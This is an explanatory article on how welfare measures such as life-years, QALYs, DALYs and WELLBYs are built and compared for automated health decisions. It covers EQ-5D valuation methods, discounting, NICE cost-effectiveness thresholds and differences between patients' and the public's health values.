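# Measuring and comparing people's wellbeing for automated decisions: life-years, quality-adjusted life years and their alternatives

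## What a welfare measure has to do before a machine can use it

A welfare measure assigns a number to how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers and economists call this welfare or wellbeing, interchangeably. Health services use such numbers to decide which treatments to pay for, and finance ministries use them to compare policies. Software now helps make some of these decisions. In 2018, for example, the United Kingdom began to offer donor livers based on a computed score of how much longer each patient would live with a transplant.

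Suppose two patients could receive the same donor liver. Patient A would live two more years without the transplant and twelve with it. Patient B would live one more year without it and nine with it. Software that ranks patients by years of life gained would offer the liver to A, who would gain ten years, compared with eight for B.

But A has other illnesses that the operation will not cure, while B would recover almost completely. Suppose both patients are at 0.5 today on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead, and the transplant would raise A to 0.6 and B to 0.9. If the software multiplies each year by the patient's health in that year, A gains 12 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 6.2 and B gains 9 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.5 = 7.6. The liver now goes to B, although the survival forecasts have not changed.

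### Four requirements of a benefit ranking

Before the software can put one patient ahead of the other, its designers have to supply four things:

1. *A unit of benefit.* This settles what can count as a gain at all. If the unit is a year of life, a treatment that ends severe pain without lengthening life has a benefit of zero.
2. *A value for each state a person may be in.* Someone has to decide that life after A's transplant is worth 0.6 and not 0.7. At 0.75, A would be back in front.
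3. *A common scale across people.* A's 0.6 and B's 0.9 must be readings on the same scale, or the comparison between 6.2 and 7.6 has no meaning.
4. *A rule for combining gains.* The simplest rule is to add them up and choose the largest total. Other rules give extra weight to people who are badly off.

Economists divide the work in a similar way. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, start with a wellbeing measure that turns each possible outcome into a list of numbers, one for each person. A social welfare function then ranks the outcomes by comparing these lists. They add a further component for uncertainty, which the liver case also needs because "twelve years" is an average over patients, some of whom die soon after surgery. Software that works only with averages treats a guaranteed gain of ten years as equal to an even chance of gaining twenty years or none.

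The choice of social welfare function can change a ranking even when everyone agrees on the wellbeing numbers. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* contrasts the utilitarian rule, which adds the numbers as they stand, with prioritarian rules, which first pass each number through a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. If one person's lifetime wellbeing could rise from 4 to 9 and another's from 25 to 36, the utilitarian rule counts the better-off person's gain as more than twice as large, 11 against 5. Taking square roots first makes both gains equal to 1, and taking logarithms makes the worse-off person's gain the larger one.

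A prioritarian rule also requires a common scale that can compare people's levels of welfare as well as changes in them, because the software has to identify who is worse off in order to favour them. Adding up gains only requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's.

### Four units of benefit

The simplest unit is the life-year, which is one year of one person's life, whatever its quality. Patient A gains 12 − 2 = 10 life-years.

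A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health, or the equivalent in a longer period of worse health. Health economists calculate QALYs by multiplying the years in each state by a health weight, also called a utility. Four years at a weight of 0.5 make 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs. A negative weight stands for a state worse than being dead. Most weights come from interviews in which members of the public trade length of life against quality.

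A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for death, the reverse of the QALY scale, so a good treatment gains QALYs and averts DALYs. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main user of the unit, compares each death with a reference lifespan based on the lowest death rates it observed anywhere. In the 2019 edition, this gives a person aged 50 another 39 years. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies at 50 therefore accounts for 10 × 0.2 + 39 = 41 DALYs, even if other illnesses would have killed them at 60.

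A wellbeing-year (WELLBY) is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year (OECD, *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*). *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (HM Treasury, 2021) gives the standard survey question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" A treatment that raises a patient's answer from 5 to 7 for three years produces 2 × 3 = 6 wellbeing-years. Frijters and Krekel (2025), in *WELLBY*, present the unit as a measure of both the quality and the length of life. To measure length, though, the calculation also needs the score that is as bad as being dead, which no respondent can report.

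These units have no fixed conversion rate. A new friendship may add wellbeing-years but no QALYs, because a health questionnaire has no question about friends.

### What the units are supposed to measure

The choice of unit depends on an older question about what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its intensity and duration. Researchers who follow this account ask people at random moments of the day how they feel, or have them fill in a diary about the day before. MacKay, in *Calculating QALYs*, calls these measures experienced utility metrics, and notes that many people reasonably reject hedonism because raising children or finishing a doctorate can be worth a great deal to someone while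 bringing plenty of stress and little pleasure.

The standard philosophical objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences they liked. Most people say they would refuse to be connected to it, although on the hedonist account their lives would go better inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry warns against dismissing hedonism because of that case alone. It also describes an objection in which a soul must choose between eighty years as a human being and a life of any length as a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures. If value is intensity times duration, the oyster's life must be better if it is long enough. QALYs have the same property, since eighty years at a weight of 1 come to less than 8,001 years at 0.01. No human lives that long, but a total over many people can easily reach such figures, so tiny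 gains to thousands can outweigh one person's life.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this account largely because choices can be observed, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. Most health weights fit this account too, since they come from interviews that record how strongly people prefer to avoid a health state. MacKay calls the results decision utility metrics.

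People can want things that do them no good, which is a problem for measuring wellbeing by satisfied desires. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. An addict satisfies far more desires than other people do, but does not seem better off. Desire theorists answer by counting only informed desires, or only desires about one's life as a whole. Adler and Decancq, who favour a preference account, likewise assume that someone has first corrected the preferences for misinformation and inconsistency. People disagree about how much correction is proper, so the designers of software that uses preferences have to decide how much to make.

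Life satisfaction, the basis of the wellbeing-year, is harder to classify. Most philosophers treat it as a separate theory of wellbeing. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) suggests reading it as a summary of a person's desires about their whole life, which would make it a desire theory. Life satisfaction also differs from feeling happy. A high income raises life satisfaction more than momentary happiness, so a program that maximised life satisfaction would spend its budget differently from one that maximised momentary happiness.

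Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Critics call this elitist because it lets an outsider judge someone better off when that person disagrees. A list also does not by itself meet the second requirement, because somebody must still decide how much friendship makes up for how much lost health. The United Nations' Human Development Index averages several such goods, so it needs weights of this sort. The DALY is designed to measure only health, which is one item on most lists. The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposes another health metric of this type, which values a state by how far it limits a person's activities and how much suffering it involves. Life-years fit no account closely, because they record only that the person is alive.

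Using one of these measures does not require accepting the theory of welfare it is paired with. A hedonist can accept interview-based health weights as a rough guide to how illness feels, though HM Treasury cautions that what people expect to make them happy often differs from what does. MacKay offers a reason to use such weights that does not depend on any theory of welfare. Citizens disagree about the good life, and averaging their preferences may be a fair procedure when officials have to act. A health service can therefore use QALYs without holding that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, but it then needs to defend the procedure, including the choice of whom to ask.

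### Ordinal and cardinal numbers

Numbers that only put things in order are ordinal. If a patient prefers no pain to mild pain and mild pain to severe pain, then 3, 2, 1 describes those preferences correctly, and so does 100, 2, 1. The ranking doesn't show whether relief from severe pain is a bigger gain than relief from mild pain, so software cannot add up ordinal numbers to find the greatest benefit.

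That requires cardinal numbers, where the differences between numbers are meaningful. Temperature is the usual example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions, so 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

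A utility function is a set of numbers that represents one person's preferences. Like a temperature scale, it has an arbitrary zero and unit. Arbital's *Utility function*, an online explainer, gives the example of someone who assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The numbers describe choices between gambles, so this person is indifferent between vanilla for certain and a 62.5 per cent chance of chocolate and otherwise none, because 0.625 × 8 = 5. Doubling all the numbers, or adding 5 to each, changes none of these choices. The step from vanilla to chocolate also stays 60 per cent as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

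A QALY needs more than this, because it multiplies a weight by a number of years. If we add 1 to every health weight in the example of the two liver patients, but still count years after death as zero, the differences between the living states stay the same. But A now gains 12 × 1.6 − 2 × 1.5 = 16.2 and B gains 9 × 1.9 − 1 × 1.5 = 15.6, so the liver goes back to A. The calculation works only if zero on the scale is the value of being dead. The same condition applies to life satisfaction when someone uses it to value extra years. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* points out that, even for gains in quality alone, adding up scores treats every point on the scale as equally valuable, so a rise from 2 to 3 counts the same as a rise from 7 to 8.

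None of this yet makes one person's numbers comparable with another's. Adler and Decancq illustrate the problem with the preferences of two people, here called Ines and Karl, over three situations.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Karl | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Ines, multiplied by 50 | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| Karl, plus 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 |

If we multiply Ines's numbers by 50 and leave Karl's unchanged, she is far better off than he is in situation 1, and moving to situation 2 gives her 100 points and him 4. If we instead keep her original numbers and add 10 to his, she is worse off than he is in situation 1, and the same move gives her 2 points and him 4. Both versions describe Ines's and Karl's preferences equally well, including their preferences between gambles. The common scale is therefore a separate assumption, which we cannot derive from any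 amount of data about each person's own choices. For the QALY, people stipulate that full health is 1 and being dead is 0 for everybody. Many economists have doubted that any such stipulation can be based on facts.

### When a program applies the number

Committees have used welfare measures that contain all these assumptions for decades. Beard (2020), in *How to put a price on a life*, describes two patients with COVID-19 and one ventilator. One patient is young and otherwise healthy, and the other is elderly, with several illnesses and early dementia. A QALY calculation favours the young patient. Beard also reports the concern of the philosopher and doctor Bryan Mukandi that, because type 2 diabetes is more common among people with low incomes, giving diabetics lower scores may carry an existing disadvantage into the next decision. A committee that notices this can set the score aside for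 a particular patient, but a program that ranks patients by QALYs will give the diabetic the lower score in every hospital that runs it until someone changes the code.

A committee's exceptions may reflect prejudice as much as insight, and nobody can rerun its deliberations with one fact changed. But with software, an auditor can change a single input and see the effect on the ranking, provided that the designers have documented the value judgements where others can find them.

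Engineers often choose a measure of social welfare without realizing it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, define social welfare as the average over a population of w × u, where u is the benefit a person gets from a policy and w is the weight the planner gives that person. They show that ordinary training for accuracy is a special case. If u is 1 when the model predicts a person's case correctly and 0 when it does not, and everyone has a weight of 1, the average is the model's accuracy. An engineer who trains a hospital warning system for accuracy has therefore chosen a social welfare function. A model that is right about 95 patients in 100 has the same accuracy whichever five it misses, even if those five will die without a warning.

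Rosenfeld and Xu would replace the constant u with the value each person gets from a correct prediction. This creates a new difficulty, since people know more about that value than the system does and have a reason to overstate it. If a program moves patients up the list for reporting worse pain, some will exaggerate their pain. One failure Rosenfeld and Xu expect in such systems is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people are rewarded for changing it. This is a conjecture about when learning systems are likely to go wrong, and they have not measured how often it happens.

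Optimisation can cause problems even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose a hundred candidates for an organ would each gain five QALYs, and the predictions err at random by up to one QALY in either direction. The software picks the highest prediction, which will be close to six, almost one QALY more than the recipient gains. This error does little harm to the choice, since any candidate would have gained as much. But if the error comes from a health weight that is too high for one condition, patients with that condition move up the list at every offer, ahead of others who would have gained more.

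## How a quality-adjusted life year is built

The weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in the example of the two liver patients were assumptions. Real weights come from patients, who describe their health on a questionnaire, and from members of the public, who decide in interviews how bad the described states would be to live in. Analysts then multiply each weight by the time a patient spends in the state, count later years for less than earlier ones, and compare the total with the cost of the treatment.

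### Describing health with the EQ-5D

Most QALY calculations in the United Kingdom start from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire introduced in 1990 by the EuroQol Group, an international network of researchers. It covers five dimensions of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each dimension (no, some and extreme problems), and a 2009 version has five (no, slight, moderate, severe and extreme problems). The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which treatments the health service in England should pay for. Its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that NICE prefers the EQ-5D for all adults so that its evaluations are consistent.

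A patient's answers form a five-digit code, with one digit for each dimension. In the five-level version, 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst possible state, according to *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), a summary from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics. In the three-level version, 21232 describes someone with some trouble walking, no trouble washing or dressing, some trouble with usual activities, extreme pain and moderate anxiety. In the five-level version, the same code describes a much healthier person, whose pain is moderate and whose other problems are slight. A program that reads these codes therefore needs the questionnaire version as well as the code.

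Three levels on each of five dimensions give 243 possible states (3⁵), and five levels give 3,125 (5⁵). The extra levels let people report minor problems they would otherwise leave out. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, analysed two rounds of a national health survey. The share of adults with the code 11111 fell from 59.6 per cent in 2014, on the three-level version, to 44.6 per cent in 2017, on the five-level version. Different people took part in the two rounds, so the new questionnaire may not account for the whole drop.

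Everyone with the same code receives the same weight, whatever disease they have. This lets NICE compare a cancer drug with a treatment for eczema, but it also means that problems outside the five dimensions, such as poor sight or hearing, which have no question of their own, count only if they affect one of the five. Patients describe their health on the day they fill in the form, so someone with severe migraine may score 11111 between attacks.

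### Valuing a state by time trade-off

In a time trade-off interview, the respondent imagines living in some state of health for ten years and then dying. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health instead. If the respondent accepts eight healthy years but refuses six, the interviewer tries lengths in between until the two lives seem equally good. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* describes interviews of this kind about a disease that makes the skin blister. The researchers divided the final number of healthy years by ten, so someone who finds seven years in full health as good as ten in the state gives it a weight of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

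The arithmetic relies on the QALY formula itself, under which ten years at an unknown weight *w* are worth 10*w* and seven years in full health are worth 7 × 1. If the respondent finds them equally good, then 10*w* = 7.

This method fails for states that the respondent considers worse than being dead, because even zero healthy years would be better than ten years in such a state. Interviewers solve the problem by adding ten healthy years, called lead time, before the state begins. The respondent compares ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state with *x* years in full health. At the point of indifference, 10 + 10*w* = *x*, so

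*w* = (*x* − 10) / 10.

A respondent who is indifferent at *x* = 6 would give up four of the healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the weight is −0.4. The lowest possible answer, *x* = 0, gives a weight of −1. Most recent valuation studies combine the ordinary and lead-time tasks in a method called composite time trade-off, which *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes.

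The limit of −1 comes from the design of the task, not from respondents' beliefs. In the 1993 interviews behind the older UK value set, respondents compared immediate death with *x* years in the bad state followed by 10 − *x* years in full health. A respondent who is indifferent between the two gives the bad state a weight *w* such that *xw* + (10 − *x*) = 0. Someone who would accept at most three months in the state to get the healthy years that follow has a weight of −9.75 ÷ 0.25 = −39. A few such answers would have dominated any average, so the researchers rescaled the negative values so that none fell below −1.

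### Other valuation methods

Health economists use three other methods to value the same states. All four appear in the table below.

| Method | What the respondent does | How the weight follows | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | Gives up years of life to avoid the state | Healthy years ÷ years in the state | Each year of life is worth as much as the next |
| Standard gamble | Accepts a risk of immediate death for a chance of full health | The lowest acceptable chance of full health | People weigh outcomes by their probabilities |
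| Rating scale | Marks the state on a line from worst to best imaginable health | Position on the line, rescaled so that dead is 0 | Equal distances on the line are equal differences in value |
| Discrete choice | Picks the better of two states, many times over | A statistical model of how often people pick each state | The model has some other link to full health and being dead |

A respondent in a standard gamble chooses between living in a given health state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. If a 70 per cent chance of full health is just enough to make the treatment worthwhile, the state's weight is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

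The time trade-off and the standard gamble agree only if people are risk-neutral over life-years, meaning that they are indifferent between ten more years for certain and an even chance of twenty years or none. Most people would take the ten years. Suppose someone values a healthy life of *t* years at √*t*, so that each further year adds a little less, and suppose that an illness removes a fixed share of the value of any period. If this person is indifferent between ten years with the illness and seven in full health, the time trade-off gives a weight of 0.7. But √7 ÷ √10 is 0.84, so ten years with the illness have 84 per cent of the value of ten healthy years. In a standard gamble, the person would therefore accept a risk of death of at most 16 per cent, which gives a weight of 0.84.

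Neither weight correctly predicts all of this person's choices. At 0.84, ten years in the state come to 8.4 QALYs, more than the 7 QALYs from seven healthy years, although the person is indifferent between them. A weight of 0.7 implies that the person would accept a cure with a 30 per cent risk of death, but they would refuse it. We can correct the standard gamble or the time trade-off for the shape of someone's preferences, but because a QALY is simply the weight multiplied by the years, no weight will make it fit a person who is not risk-neutral.

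A further condition is constant proportional trade-off, which means that someone who would give up three years out of ten to be healthy would also give up six out of twenty. QALY calculations depend on it because analysts apply a weight from a ten-year question to states that last a week or half a lifetime. The condition fails for people who care less about distant years. For example, someone might discount the future at 3.5 per cent a year and always consider a year in the state 0.735 times as good as a healthy year at the same date. They would be indifferent between ten years in the state and seven healthy years, since the three years they give up come last and matter least. For twenty years in the state, the equivalent would be about 13.2 healthy years, so the weight would drop from 0.70 to 0.66.

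Discounting thus makes weights from time trade-off too low. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, makes them too high, because respondents who already think of the ten years as theirs are reluctant to give any up. Brouwer, in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, an expert report for NICE, lists both among the method's known biases. He also points out that researchers have no gold standard to check a weight against, because nobody can observe a preference directly and every answer reflects both the preference and the method. The two biases may largely cancel, but this would be hard to confirm.

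When researchers try several methods on the same people, standard gambles usually produce the highest weights and rating scales the lowest. People sacrifice nothing when they use a rating scale, and they tend to spread their marks along the whole line. The EQ-5D includes such a scale, on which patients rate their own health from 0 to 100. In the 2017 survey that Cheng and colleagues analysed, the average rating was 79.2, while the public's weights for the same people's EQ-5D codes averaged 0.891. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the bottom of the rating scale is the worst imaginable health, not death. NICE accepts health weights only from methods in which respondents make choices, which rules out rating scales.

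Discrete choice questions are easier to answer than time trade-offs. A respondent might compare a state with severe pain and no anxiety to one with slight pain and severe anxiety, and pick the better one. The more consistently people prefer one state, the further apart the model places the two. But if neither option mentions death or length of life, the results have an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale, and researchers need other data before they can multiply them by years.

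Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, estimated health-state weights for England. Each of their 996 respondents completed ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices, and they used a joint model to calculate the weights. Only 5.1 per cent of the states were valued as worse than dead, compared with more than a third in the older UK value set. Reviewers objected to the data and the joint model. Devlin and her co-authors contested many of these points, but NICE declined to use the results. Brouwer thought the weights might well be right, but advised a new study because every decision that used them would be open to the same doubts.

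### The 2026 UK valuation study

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) reports that study. The researchers interviewed 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, 1,102 by video call and 98 in person. The sample matched the UK population in age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Each participant valued ten states by composite time trade-off, giving 12,000 answers. The researchers left out discrete choices because their steering group wanted weights that did not depend on a contested way of combining two kinds of data.

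Many of the other design choices respond to problems in the English study. Too many of its answers had fallen on convenient values such as 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and some respondents had valued a plainly worse state above a better one. According to the 2023 protocol by Rowen and colleagues, about thirteen interviewers would each do roughly a hundred interviews, with weekly checks on their work. If 40 per cent or more of an interviewer's interviews broke the rules, the team would discard the data and retrain the interviewer. Participants practised both versions of the task before they began. At the end they saw their states ranked according to their answers and could mark any they wanted to reconsider. The researchers excluded the marked values from the analysis.

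The participants valued only 102 of the 3,125 states. Of these, 86 come from the international protocol, and the team added 16 that had improved predictions in an earlier valuation among Native Americans. A statistical model estimates the weights of the remaining 3,023 states by treating each weight as 1 minus a deduction for each dimension. Each dimension has four possible deductions, one for each level below "no problems", so the value set consists of 20 numbers.

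This additive model assumes that severe pain lowers the weight by the same amount whether or not the patient is also depressed. Critics of the English study had asked for a model that included interactions between dimensions. Rowen and colleagues replied in the protocol that they knew of no evidence that interactions were needed, and that estimating all of them would require people to value an unmanageable number of states. The first reply is weaker, because a set of states that suits an additive model is not designed to reveal interactions.

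Rowen and colleagues estimated the deductions with a random effects Tobit model. The random effects allow for some people giving generally higher or lower answers than others, so that ten answers from one person don't count as ten independent opinions. The Tobit part deals with the limit of −1. A participant who chooses *x* = 0 in the lead-time task may consider the state even worse than −1, but has no more years to give up. The model therefore treats the answer as "−1 or lower". An ordinary regression would treat it as exactly −1, which would make the worst states look better than people think they are. The team acknowledges that no single model could account for every feature of the data.

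The worst state, 55555, has a weight of −0.567, so the deductions for the worst level of all five dimensions add up to 1.567. In the interview, this weight means that ten healthy years followed by ten years in this state are as good as 4.33 healthy years. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary by the health economics research organisation OHE, points out that pain still has the greatest influence on the weights. NICE has used the new value set since 27 August 2026. This change favours treatments that lengthen life over those that only improve it.

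### Scoring a state

The older UK value set for the three-level questionnaire, published in 1997, is short enough to work through by hand. It has the following deductions:

| Dimension | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

Any state other than full health loses another 0.081. A state with at least one dimension at level 3 loses a further 0.269, which health economists call the N3 term. For the patient with code 21232, the weight is

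1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0 − 0.036 − 0.386 − 0.071 − 0.269 = 0.088.

Under this value set, a year in that state is worth about a month of full health. If a painkiller reduces the pain from extreme to moderate, the code becomes 21222 and the weight rises to 0.620. The gain is 0.532, and more than half of it comes from removing the N3 term.

Suppose a second patient has the same problems but is also extremely anxious, with code 21233. The painkiller raises this patient's weight from −0.077 to 0.186, a gain of only 0.263, because the extreme anxiety means the N3 term still applies. Software with one dose to allocate would give it to the first patient, who is already better off and gets the same relief from pain. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) found in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the N3 term applies to 211 of the 243 states. A purely additive value set, such as the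 new one for the UK, gives both patients the same gain for the same pain relief.

Analysts normally leave this arithmetic to software. Morton and Nijjar (2026), in *Methods for Analysing 'EQ-5D' Data and Calculating 'EQ-5D' Index Scores*, document a free package for the programming language R that takes a code, a version of the questionnaire and a country, and returns a weight. The package contains 49 national value sets for the five-level version. The weight depends on the country chosen. For example, 55555 is −0.567 with the UK's weights and −0.733 with those in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*. If a programmer chooses the wrong country, the output will still look like a plausible weight.

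### Multiplying by time

Suppose a patient would live four more years at a quality weight of 0.5 without a treatment, and six more years at 0.7 with it. The patient would have 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 QALYs with the treatment and 4 × 0.5 = 2 without it, so the gain is 2.2. Better health during the first four years accounts for 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of this gain, and the two extra years account for 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

In real appraisals, the weights change as a disease progresses, and trials usually end long before the patients die. Analysts therefore build a model that moves imaginary patients between states such as "stable" and "relapsed", multiplies the time spent in each state by its weight, and adds up the results. Biz and colleagues examined the models behind 39 NICE decisions. Almost all the models projected at least ten years ahead, and one covered eighty years. Most also lowered the weights as patients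 aged, in line with the general population. Cheng and colleagues put the average weight in England at 0.934 for ages 16 to 24 and 0.812 from 75 onwards. With this adjustment, curing an 80-year-old would add roughly 0.8 QALYs for each extra year of life, rather than 1.

### Discounting later years

Analysts also discount, counting a cost or a QALY for less the later it arrives. NICE's long-standing rate is 3.5 per cent a year for both. If we count the first year in full, divide the second by 1.035, the third by 1.035² and so on, six years come to 5.52 and four years to 3.80. The treatment then brings 0.7 × 5.52 = 3.86 QALYs against 0.5 × 3.80 = 1.90, and the gain falls from 2.2 to 1.96.

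Few people dispute that money should be discounted, since a health service that pays later can use the money in the meantime. The case for discounting health is less obvious. A year of life forty years from now will be as good for the person who lives it as a year now, but at an annual discount rate of 3.5 per cent, a QALY gained then counts for a quarter of one gained today. Discounting therefore greatly reduces the value assigned to vaccines and to programmes that help people stop smoking.

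The main argument for discounting health is that discounting costs alone leads to absurd advice. At 3.5 per cent a year, a programme that costs £30,000 and produces one QALY has a discounted cost of about £15,100 if the health service postpones it by twenty years, but its undiscounted benefit is still one QALY. Waiting another twenty years would make it cheaper still, so postponing would always look better than starting. Discounting costs and benefits at the same rate removes this incentive to wait, but the argument does not show that 3.5 per cent is the right rate.

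Analysts also risk discounting twice. People who care less about distant years give lower weights in time trade-off interviews, as in the earlier example, where a true weight of 0.735 came out as 0.70. If an analyst then discounts the resulting QALYs, the same impatience lowers the total a second time.

### Cost per QALY and the NICE threshold

If the treatment costs £66,000 more than the alternative, the cost per QALY is £66,000 ÷ 2.2 = £30,000. Health economists call this the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. Discounting raises the ratio to about £33,700 if the whole cost falls in the first year.

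NICE compares the ratio with a threshold range, which has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. The treatment falls within this range on either calculation. The government chose the range, which replaced one of £20,000 to £30,000. This was the first change in more than two decades, according to Building Better Healthcare's *NICE hikes cost-effectiveness threshold for new NHS drugs* (2025). NICE (2026) already recommends 91 per cent of the roughly 70 medicines it evaluates each year, and expects the higher range to add three to five approvals. For severe conditions, NICE multiplies the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 before making the comparison. A factor of 1.2 would reduce the undiscounted ratio in our example to exactly £25,000.

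The threshold matters because the money has other uses. If the health service would otherwise have produced one QALY per £15,000, then £66,000 would have bought 4.4 QALYs for other patients, who would lose twice as much health as the treatment creates. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the health service was producing a QALY for about £13,000. On that estimate, both the old range and the new one are too high to maximise health. NICE's reasons for the increase include support for the life sciences industry, which is a separate aim.

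A program that ranks treatments by their cost per QALY can also go wrong in a simple way. A treatment that saves £66,000 and loses 2.2 QALYs has a ratio of −£66,000 ÷ −2.2, which is again £30,000. This does happen in practice: in three of the models that Biz and colleagues reran, the new treatment produced fewer QALYs than the old one. A safer formula converts the cost into QALYs and subtracts it:

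net health benefit = QALYs gained − extra cost ÷ threshold.

At a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, the treatment that gains 2.2 QALYs for £66,000 has a net benefit of 2.2 − 1.89 = 0.31 QALYs. The treatment that loses 2.2 QALYs and saves £66,000 has a net benefit of −2.2 + 1.89 = −0.31 QALYs, so the program can distinguish the two. At £25,000 per QALY, the net benefits are −0.44 and 0.44, and the cheaper, less effective treatment becomes the better choice.

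### The DALY and its disability weights

DALYs reverse the calculation and count what a person loses against a standard of long life in full health. In the simplest case a disability weight is 1 minus a health weight. Suppose that our patient is 50 and that the standard is full health until 89. Without treatment, the patient lives four years at a disability weight of 0.5 and dies 35 years early, a loss of 4 × 0.5 + 35 = 37 DALYs. With treatment, the loss is 6 × 0.3 + 33 = 34.8. The treatment averts 2.2 DALYs, the same number as the QALYs it gains. (In the Global Burden of Disease study the standard shifts a little with the age at death, so the match would not be exact.)

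In practice the weights do not mirror each other, because they come from different questions. For the first editions of the study, in the 1990s, health professionals answered person trade-off questions, in which they decided how many people with one condition would balance a given number with another. For the 2010 edition, researchers surveyed the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and chose the healthier one. A statistical model converted the choices into distances between conditions, much as one does for discrete choices between EQ-5D states.

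To link these distances to death, some of the internet respondents compared a health programme that saves a thousand people from a fatal illness with one that prevents a larger number of cases of a non-fatal disease. Their answers placed the distances on a scale from 0 to 1. The same edition of the study dropped discounting, which had previously been set at 3 per cent.

Asking who is healthier is narrower than asking which life someone would prefer. A blind person may be otherwise fit and free of pain, so respondents could reasonably call that person fairly healthy and still be willing to give up many years of life to keep their own sight. The disability weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 in the early editions to about 0.2 in 2010, so preventing a year of blindness counted for about a third as much as before, although blindness itself had not changed.

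## Who is asked, and how far the answer moves when the values change

The Global Burden of Disease study changed its question when it began to survey the public instead of health professionals, so nobody can say how much of the fall in the weight for blindness came from the new respondents. QALY calculations also require a choice of whom to ask, usually the public or patients.

NICE has patients describe their health, but the values given to those health states come from the general public, as NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* explains. Many respondents have never been in anything like the states they judge, so they have to imagine being unable to walk or living with extreme pain.

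### The gap between patients and the public

Patients often give their own condition a higher weight than other people do. Sackett and Torrance (1978), in *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public*, found that the public gave life on kidney dialysis an average weight of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56. Boyd, Sutherland and colleagues (1990), in *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?*, studied colostomies, which are surgical openings in the abdomen that let waste leave the body. People without a colostomy gave the condition a weight of about 0.80, and people with one gave it 0.92.

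Reviews differ on how general this gap is. Dolders and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2006 and found no significant difference between patients' values and the public's. Peeters and Stiggelbout also pooled earlier studies, in 2010, but found that patients gave higher values.

Patients' higher weight for life on dialysis strengthens the case for keeping them alive on it but weakens the case for giving them a transplant, so it does not always help them. Suppose dialysis keeps someone alive for ten years. This produces 3.9 QALYs with the public's weight and 5.6 with the patients'. If a transplant would instead give this person ten years at a weight of 0.8, it would gain 4.1 QALYs over dialysis with the public's weight but only 2.4 with the patients'.

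### Adaptation, ignorance and response shift

One explanation for the gap is adaptation. People who become ill learn new skills, give up some activities and take up others, and their mood often recovers. Their lives then go better than in the first months, even if the illness is no milder.

Adaptation alone would not produce a gap if healthy people could foresee it, but they may not know what the illness is like. Someone who imagines going blind tends to think about the day it happens and what they could no longer do, and thinks little about the conversations, meals and music that would stay the same.

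Response shift is a change in how patients answer, which can happen without any change in how they feel. After years of severe pain, a patient may call pain "moderate" that they would once have called "severe". Patients may also come to care less about sport and more about family. This change in priorities is harder to dismiss as a measurement error, because it may be a real change in what is good for them.

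Researchers have tried to separate these explanations. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people of similar backgrounds record their moods on handheld computers when prompted at random moments over a week. The two groups reported similar moods on average, although the healthy participants had expected dialysis to make people far less happy. This supports adaptation and ignorance but does not rule out response shift, since patients who had begun rating their moods more generously would produce the same data.

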